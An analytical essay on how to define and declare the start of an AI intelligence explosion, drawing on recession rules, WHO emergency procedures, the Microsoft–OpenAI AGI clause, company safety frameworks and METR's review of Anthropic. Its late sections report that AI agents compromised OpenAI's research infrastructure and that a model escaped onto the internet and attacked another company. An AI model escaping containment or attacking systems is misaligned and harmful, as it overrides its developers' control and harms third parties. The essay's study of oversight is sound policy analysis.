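The best-known mechanical rule for recessions is two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. NBER rejects it, partly because it doesn't measure how deep the fall is and would have missed the 2001 recession, which did not include two such quarters in a row. The rule also depends on figures that may be revised. US GDP appeared to fall in the first two quarters of 2022, but a revision two years later turned the second fall into slight growth.

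Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed a better rule in 2019. She wanted a trigger for automatic payments to households, so that help would arrive early in a recession without a new vote in Congress. The condition is

U₃ − min(U₃ over the previous 12 months) ≥ 0.5 percentage points

where U₃ is the average unemployment rate over the latest three months. It uses one series, which the government publishes monthly and barely revises. On the unemployment figures as they now stand, the condition was met early in 2008, about nine months before the committee's announcement. In 2020 it was met by April's figures, which came out in early May, a month before the announcement.

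In July 2024 the Sahm rule signalled a recession, but few economists believed it. Unemployment had been 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July. The average of 4.13% was 0.53 points above the previous year's lowest three-month average, 3.6%. Sahm herself doubted that a recession had begun. Part of the rise came from people entering the labour force, many of them immigrants, rather than from layoffs. When NBER updated its list of turning points in October 2025, the latest peak was still February 2020. NBER's committee has never taken more than 12 months to announce a peak, so the signal was almost certainly a false alarm.

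The Sahm rule, which uses rising unemployment to identify the start of a recession, had matched every US recession since 1970 but gave a false signal when unemployment rose for an unfamiliar reason. A similar rule for AI would be much harder to get right because there are no past intelligence explosions to fit it to. The 2024 jump in the Epoch Capabilities Index, caused by reasoning models, was the same kind of false signal.

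Mechanical rules can still be useful despite false alarms. If the law had required Sahm's payments in 2024, some households would have received money that the economy did not need, which is a tolerable mistake. A false alarm would do even less harm if the rule only convened a panel.

### Declaring a health emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) combines a mechanical rule with judgement. Its International Health Regulations, a legally binding agreement with almost 200 parties, require each country to assess unusual health events using four questions:

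1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A country that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours. The questions are crude on purpose, since a notification only alerts people who can judge the event and doesn't itself declare anything.

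The second stage is the declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern". Hemmat et al. (2025) list three criteria: the event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. There is no minimum number of cases or deaths. The third criterion concerns whether countries need to act together, which is close to what MacAskill wants his threshold to mark. This is a different question from when an epidemic truly began, which a panel of biologists might be asked to judge.

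WHO's director-general makes the decision after consulting the affected country and an emergency committee of outside experts. If the director-general and the country cannot agree within 48 hours, the process continues. The country can present its case to the committee but cannot ask to postpone the meeting. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the country. WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask the country to verify them, with an initial reply due within 24 hours. An AI panel would need similar powers, because a company might keep quiet about its progress just as a government might hide an outbreak that could damage its trade.

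These provisions did not prevent a serious delay in 2014. The West African Ebola outbreak began in Guinea in December 2013, and WHO knew of it by March. The emergency committee first met on 6 and 7 August, as WHO recorded at the time, and WHO made the declaration the next day. By then, according to EBSCO's *WHO Categorizes West African Ebola Outbreak as International Concern* (2022), the affected countries had reported about 1,700 cases and 930 deaths. The committee needed only two days, but WHO had taken four months to convene it. Internal emails that came out later showed that WHO officials had worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. A panel that meets only when a senior official calls it is vulnerable to such pressure, however independent its members are.

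WHO's emergency committee met early in the outbreak of the new coronavirus, on 22 and 23 January 2020, but its members split about evenly over whether it was an international emergency, and WHO did not declare one. The committee met again on 30 January, when nearly all members were in favour, and the director-general declared an emergency that day. In that week confirmed cases had risen from fewer than 600 to more than 7,700, partly because China was testing more people. A week's delay would matter less in AI. Even if AI were progressing ten times as fast as it is today, a week would bring about ten weeks of progress at the current rate.

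The split committee complained that it had only two options, emergency or no emergency, and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. When governments amended the Regulations in 2024, however, they rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events short of an emergency and added a "pandemic emergency" tier above the existing emergency. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) gives four conditions that a communicable disease must meet to qualify for the new tier. The disease must be spreading widely across countries, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing each of these. It must also require rapid action across the whole of government and society.

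The phrase "at high risk" is worth copying because it lets experts make a declaration before the damage has happened, and makes clear that they are judging a probability. If an AI panel's definition included a high risk of the pace doubling within six months, the panel could act without waiting for the doubling, though it would be relying on forecasts, which AI experts have often got wrong. The missing lower tier would probably be more useful for AI than another one at the top, since the hard cases are likely to come early.

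A declaration imposes few obligations, because the temporary recommendations that the director-general issues are not binding and expire after three months unless renewed. Many governments did little after the January 2020 declaration and acted only in March, when WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal force under the Regulations. By late 2025, 11 countries had rejected the 2024 amendments that created the new tier. Seven were waiting for parliamentary approval, but Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons. A convention on AI could hardly work if the country meant to host it and pause first did not recognise the declaration.

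### A panel for artificial general intelligence

The precedent closest in subject to MacAskill's panel was a clause in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft's rights would cover only technology developed before artificial general intelligence (AGI). The contract, which became public as a court exhibit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). VentureBeat reported that, under the early arrangement, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide whether AGI had arrived.

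Almost every part of that definition is open to argument. "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages, and a system might outperform people in tests long before anyone employed it. The companies later added a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but this test would measure the wrong thing. A company could earn $100 billion from many ordinary products, or build a system far beyond human ability and lose money on it. Someone would also have to judge whether a system could earn profits that it had not yet earned.

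Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 with or without AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how they defined AGI.

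The arrangement lasted six months. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. There is no public sign that the panel ever met.

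The companies had several reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers, so the change doesn't prove that a contract can't depend on expert judgement about AI. But with billions of dollars at stake and plenty of legal advice, they ended up preferring a calendar date to a finding about AGI. They had also been reducing what depended on that finding. In 2019 it would have cut Microsoft off from new technology altogether. By October 2025 it affected much less, and by the following April nothing. Governments that had promised to pause at a threshold would face a similar temptation to renegotiate as they approached it.

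The October panel had another weakness, which matters more for a pause: it could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. This suited the contract, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and might do so too early. If a declaration would trigger a pause, the developer has an incentive not to declare and may never do so. The panel would then have nothing to verify, so it must be able to open an inquiry itself.

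### The geologists' refusal

Experts may also decide that a change is real but has no proper starting date. Geologists considered whether this was true of the Anthropocene, a proposed epoch in which human activity dominates the planet's surface and climate. A working group set up in 2009 spent almost 15 years on the question before proposing a start in 1952, when fallout from hydrogen bomb tests left plutonium in sediments around the world. It chose the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario as the reference point.

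In March 2024 the subcommission above the working group, which is responsible for the most recent period of geological time, rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4. The subcommission's chair disputed the vote's validity, but the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld it. Few opponents doubted that people had transformed the Earth. They mainly objected that farming, colonisation and industry had done so over centuries or millennia, at different times in different places, and that a 1952 start date would exclude most of that change. Some geologists preferred to call the Anthropocene an "event", a looser category that needs no single starting date.

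The rules shaped this outcome by requiring a formal epoch to have a boundary that geologists can find at the same moment in rocks or sediments all over the world. The plutonium met that requirement better than farming could, but it marked something narrower than what many geologists meant by "Anthropocene". Similarly, a panel could date the first fully automated AI training run to the day, and critics could reply that AI had been speeding up research for years.

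Membership probably mattered as well. In 2019, 88% of the working group voted to treat the Anthropocene as a formal unit with a start in the mid-twentieth century. The wider subcommission, whose members had not spent years building the case, later voted three to one against. People who agree to serve on a panel about the start of an intelligence explosion may likewise be unusually willing to believe that such a start exists.

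The voters in 2024 could reject a start date for the Anthropocene and still accept the term as a description. That was a respectable scientific answer, and it had few consequences because no law or treaty depended on the date. AI experts could likewise accept "intelligence explosion" as a description but decline to name a start date, even if all of them thought that governments urgently needed to talk. Under MacAskill's plan, the convention would then never meet.

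### Separating the alarm from the date

WHO decides whether a current risk calls for action, while the recession committee dates a change that has already happened. An AI panel would do better to make these two decisions separately. Experts can judge from incomplete data whether the risk calls for governments to meet now, but their estimate of the month in which AI progress first doubled its pace will improve for years as more models and company records become available. If one announcement had to settle both, cautious members could delay the warning because they were unsure of the date.

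WHO's recommendations lapse unless someone renews them, so its experts can raise an alarm without being certain that the emergency will last. The time limit on MacAskill's pause limits the harm from a mistake in the same way. But WHO officials still hesitated over Ebola, and stopping frontier development for even a month would cost companies far more than most WHO recommendations cost anyone. The panel should therefore meet on fixed dates, and whenever a simple indicator passes a preset value, so that no official or company has to decide when to convene it.

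A second committee could work out the date afterwards, as patiently as the recession committee does. Its findings would come too late for the first convention, but they could show whether the alarm had been early, late or false, and help the panel judge the next one.

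## Which thresholds have already been written down, and what became of them?

Governments and AI companies have been setting thresholds for AI since 2023, long enough to give some evidence of how well they last. The first legal thresholds are based on the computing power used to train a model. The companies' own thresholds are based on how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic intends the one in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which is nearly what MacAskill would ask his panel to identify.

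### Computing power in law

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act, which became law the following year, set a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

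Nobody has to judge what a model can do to apply such a threshold. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text, so a developer can work out the total before training starts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

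Training DeepSeek-V3 took a third of the computation set as the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Yet it did better on many tests than the original GPT-4, whose training took about 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates. In less than two years, better methods had reduced the computation needed to match GPT-4 from above the EU threshold to well below it. Over the same period, companies bought so many chips that ordinary new models began to exceed the EU threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it.

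A software-driven explosion would make this drift much worse. In the earlier timing example, software quality doubles nine times in 17 months. If each doubling halved the training compute needed for a given ability, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 2 × 10^23, and a trigger based on training compute would miss it.

President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, before any developer had released a model publicly known to exceed its threshold. The European threshold is still in force, and the Commission can change it or impose the same duties on a capable model that falls below it. California's 2025 law kept the 10^26 threshold, but it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires a state agency to review the definitions every year. These rules are sensible ways to decide which companies must report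 to a government, but they don't detect a change in the pace of progress.

### Questions that forecasters set

Forecasting sites need criteria that strangers can check years later, so they have had to be more exact than MacAskill. In 2020 the site Metaculus asked when someone would announce a "weakly general" AI system. A single system had to meet four conditions:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the standard of an annual contest called the Loebner Prize;
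- score at least 90% on a test of common sense about what pronouns refer to;
- match the top quarter of candidates on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training;
- learn to explore the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

These conditions have become hard to check. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of candidates on SAT mathematics in 2023, but nobody outside OpenAI could check how many SAT exams its training data contained. Even a much more capable model could leave the question open, because few developers have a reason to test one on a video game from 1984.

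AI passed the Turing test with little effect on the world. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI and then pick the human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Five minutes is arguably too short, and a well-known bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor requires two-hour interviews, but arguing over the length has little to do with whether AI has become general.

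A longer list of conditions doesn't solve the problem. Metaculus's stricter question about general AI also requires a system that can assemble a scale model of a Ferrari. AI could take over all of AI research and still fail that condition because it lacked good robot hands. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that the more concrete a red line is, the "more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

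### Tripwires

The companies' thresholds are meant to track the danger more closely. Karnofsky (2024) explains the reasoning in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. A tripwire is a capability that should trigger strong and possibly expensive protections. It is part of an if-then commitment, under which a model with capability X must have protections Y in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. Until a model gets close to the tripwire, the company can work as usual while it prepares. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can also agree on what to do if it does.

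Karnofsky would reserve tripwires for threats with very high potential damage, such as a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion. He also thinks the protections a tripwire triggers should be hard enough to need planning, since a company can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk seems at all realistic. One of his six candidate tripwires is the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

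He also noted that most tests were much easier than the dangerous task, so they could reassure people only while models failed them. He therefore proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. If a model passed, no practical test would be left to show that it lacked the dangerous capability, and the developer should act on the strong possibility that the model had it.

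Karnofsky conceded that companies had published their tripwires without explaining how they chose them. He thought "building the airplane while flying it", as they were doing, was better than spending years on research first. He did not discuss enforcement.

### Three companies' versions

The next table compares Anthropic's threshold with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

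| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Twice the rate of progress in overall capabilities, plausibly in large part because of automated research | High: like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time, for several months | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
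| Full automation | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Critical: a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | AI could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost |
| Baseline | Both the rate expected without much AI help and the fastest seen without it over at least three model generations | 2024 | No years given |
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Company leadership, with advice from an internal group | Internal governance bodies |
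| What follows | Security projects, logging of AI development, alignment tests, published reports | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

Anthropic's acceleration threshold would come much earlier than OpenAI's Critical one. In the timing example, the pace doubles after 9.5 months and reaches five times its starting value after about 15. OpenAI also requires the fivefold pace to last for several months. If that means three months, the pace would be more than 20 times its starting value by the time anyone could confirm that AI had met the condition. OpenAI's alternative condition, the superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that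 the framework has no criterion for telling such a system from today's narrowly superhuman ones.

Google doesn't say what multiple of speed-up counts as substantial, so its managers could reasonably call almost any speed-up insubstantial. It requires a safety case for release and risky internal use, but "not further development".

All three let the company decide whether the threshold has been crossed. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's version for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Outsiders test OpenAI's models for some dangers, but according to the critique of its red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety document for that model.

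### How the wordings changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 the company demoted that threshold to a checkpoint and added one for AI research. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Instead, it had to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold. In March 2025 it split the AI research threshold in two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress.

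The February 2026 rewrite described acceleration as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this was ambiguous, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress, not the productivity of researchers. Conflicting estimates of the productivity uplift needed to double the rate of progress show that the two can differ widely.

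In July Anthropic found another problem. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools kept it at its old level, progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because other causes of slowdown might keep cancelling out AI's help. Its current wording therefore requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate without AI and the earlier rate, and the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

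The figures also changed between versions, and "twice the earlier pace" can mean very different amounts of progress depending on the baseline. In 2024 Anthropic estimated that effective compute, which combines bigger training runs with better algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years of that growth in a single year would be 35², or more than 1,000-fold. The July 2026 policy illustrates a doubled rate with a baseline of 9-fold growth a year (3-fold from compute and 3-fold from algorithms), which gives 9², or 81-fold, though that baseline is only an example.

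Google's threshold has become less exact over time. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists machine-learning research among the domains of the original May 2024 framework. That version gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example, and the February 2025 version gave doubling it relative to 2020–2024. The current version includes no multiple or dates. A vague threshold is easier to defend than an exact one that turns out to be wrong, but it gives outsiders almost nothing to check.

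OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, placed AI research within a broader category called model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company also dropped its "low" and "medium" levels to concentrate on High and Critical. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that in the same update OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

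### The promise to stop

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The rewrite of 24 February removed that promise. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the developer that paused can no longer do useful safety research. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

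Anthropic still commits to delaying a model that crosses its AI research threshold in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and strong evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic must do the same. Neither situation covers a close race with at least one careless rival, when a pause would be most needed but would also set Anthropic back the most. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

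GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow in practice, though it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Both views can be right. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that confidently ruling out that its threshold for entry-level research had been reached was "becoming increasingly difficult". The timing doesn't prove that this difficulty led to the rewrite, but it is what one would expect if a demanding promise gets harder to keep as it comes due.

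If-then commitments have worked better when the required action was easy to take. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. In February 2026, after the 16-person survey, it decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold but published a report on sabotage risks anyway, much as the threshold would have required. Writing a report took little enough effort that the company didn't have to settle the question first.

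Karnofsky's worry about easy tests also proved justified. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by then. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

### OpenAI's research intern and its Critical threshold

OpenAI's goal of building an automated research intern is a useful small test of how to define a milestone, because the company announced it almost a year ahead. In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have one running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026, but that it might totally fail to do so. OpenAI gave a date and a scale, but didn't specify the tasks, the success rate or an outside judge.

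OpenAI declared the goal met on time. Its description of the milestone, clearly specified tasks of up to several days under human direction, is more exact than "intern". But it doesn't specify what share of tasks the system has to complete or how much help it may have, and in OpenAI's own usage data, agents often needed help with tasks of only four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so OpenAI's verdict was probably fair in the ordinary sense of "intern". Someone who expected an intern to finish a week's project alone could have concluded from the same data that the goal had not been met.

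The disagreement matters little for a company goal, because no obligation depended on it, but it would matter a great deal for a trigger. A version usable as a trigger might have required the system to finish, say, 70% of a sealed set of three-day tasks without help, with outsiders marking the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both publish measurements of automated research, but neither has proposed values at which those measurements would trigger limits.

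OpenAI did pause work that summer, but for other reasons. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company shut down a service it used for training on 20 July after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

An incident that summer left unclear whether a model had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a neighbouring category. One of the company's models had found an unknown vulnerability, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain much more about how the threshold worked. Another possible reading was that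 a model would have to demonstrate a more severe attack, such as taking deep control of an operating system.

After tests of a later model, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". This standard is much easier to meet than proof of such capabilities, and it requires the company to show that a model is safe. Help Net Security reports that similar tests also led to the August restrictions on Astra. Most of the computing power moved to other models, so a threshold that applies to one model can change what a company works on without slowing it down much.

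### Anthropic declares its threshold met

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement through three versions of the company's prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. By the third version, Anthropic had changed its statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold to say that it had met it.

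Anthropic based the determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the determination, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the determination, which is about a trend rather than a single model.

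Relying on expectations avoids some of the delay in waiting for benchmark scores, but makes the determination much harder to check. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the determination depends on. Anthropic also hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

The earlier evidence had been close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators suggested acceleration by less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned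 towards thinking they had not. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the conclusion depended on how to treat the uncertainty, which the policy leaves to the company.

It isn't entirely clear what the declaration changes. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications", and the July version of its policy was still current on 2 December. Two of the policy's strictest provisions are the duty to have outsiders review a heavily redacted risk report and the conditional promises to delay. Both apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, and a declaration based on future models doesn't obviously make any existing model highly capable. The delay promises also cover a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but only if the company has a clear lead or its competitors all have strong safeguards.

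## Had it started by the end of 2026?

Anthropic had money at stake when it declared its threshold met, and it had written the threshold itself. The best outside check is METR's assessment of the company, published five days earlier, on 5 November. On that evidence, Anthropic's pace of progress had probably doubled. Nobody has published comparable evidence of a tenfold speedup, or of AI research that runs without people.

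### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people, and that the staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in mid-October that a METR team now had "employee-like access". The access included company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

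Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it probably relied on Anthropic's own scores for the newest models. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

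METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled since October 2025 covers only well-specified tasks. The link between benchmark scores and messier work is uncertain, so AP (2026) went further than METR when it described a company developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. The next table gives the estimates that Bot Mutiny reports, most of which use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

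| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of method, and at least one method shows almost no acceleration. METR suggests that the 1.4 may have arisen because the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and its earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

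METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. METR thus partly concedes nostalgebraist's point that Anthropic may have been getting the gain from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

The 80% matters for the choice of baseline. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Other factors alone would then have raised the pace to 1.2 times its old value, so AI makes progress

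2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would be without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also put the AI-driven part at 1.7×. If the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, the same calculation would give about 1.2 or 2.1. The central estimate therefore meets a threshold of twice the earlier pace but falls short of twice the pace without AI.

The 1.7× figure is also a rough test of the competing estimates of how much researcher uplift it takes to double progress. Anthropic's April estimate of about 40× implies that researchers would need an uplift of roughly 17× to speed up progress by 1.7×, far above the 4× its staff reported that month. Kwa's estimate implies that they would need about 2.6×, close to the 2.5× he had calculated from Anthropic's code. If METR is right about AI's share, Anthropic's conversion almost certainly overstated the uplift needed.

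METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but not most of the evidence it found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of acceleration, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR foresees no obvious bottleneck in the next year, but its reasons are not public.

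Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its private case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A second team might reach a different conclusion from the same documents. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

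Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, which is a problem for any outside panel. If a company finds a way to make AI speed up its research, rivals may learn how to copy it from the evidence of the speed-up. A company would therefore have the most reason for secrecy when a panel most needed to explain its verdict to governments. A panel could show the full evidence to a second group of reviewers without publishing it, but it would need the legal power to do so. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

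METR did not fully control the scope of its inquiry. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An expert panel would have the same problem if it couldn't require companies to answer its questions.

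Eleven weeks is also a long time for an inquiry. In the earlier timing example, a panel that began one on the day the pace doubled would finish when progress was about 2.7 times as fast as at the start, and its findings would cover only one company.

### Anthropic's statements from August to November

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that the company was less sure of this than before.

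The private version was closer to a yes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The criticism is fair, because readers could easily have taken the public wording, though accurate, to mean 1.3.

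Several figures followed within three months. Mowshowitz recalls an estimate of at least 1.5× in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's 1.9. These figures can't be read as a trend, because they come from different methods and sets of models, and a rise from one to the next may reflect better data instead of faster progress. On 6 November Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted parts, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic's declaration four days later, its latest statement on the question, supersedes the "not yet" of August. But the declaration depends partly on expectations about future models, so it doesn't establish that the pace had already doubled.

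### Whether the loop could sustain itself

A doubled pace does not show that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion", though they thought gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate of AI's effect on research productivity was too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

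The judgement came before METR's assessment. Davidson (2026), who co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, uses that assessment in *Updates from METR report* to reconsider each link in the feedback loop.

The first link runs from more capable AI to more research labour. Davidson now thinks it is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large rise in labour. The second link runs from labour to total research effort. A roughly twofold speed-up without a shortage of compute rules out the strictest bottleneck views, but compute could still run short later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case progress would slow if companies stopped adding chips. The third link runs from effort back to capability, and Davidson thinks it is somewhat stronger too, because reinforcement learning made progress easier than expected.

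He also replies to anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration. If progress sped up and AI labour was not the reason, each unit of research effort must have achieved more than expected, which strengthens the third link. But this argument works only if the easier progress lasts. If reasoning training was a one-time gain, as nostalgebraist suspects, it is weak evidence about the returns to later research.

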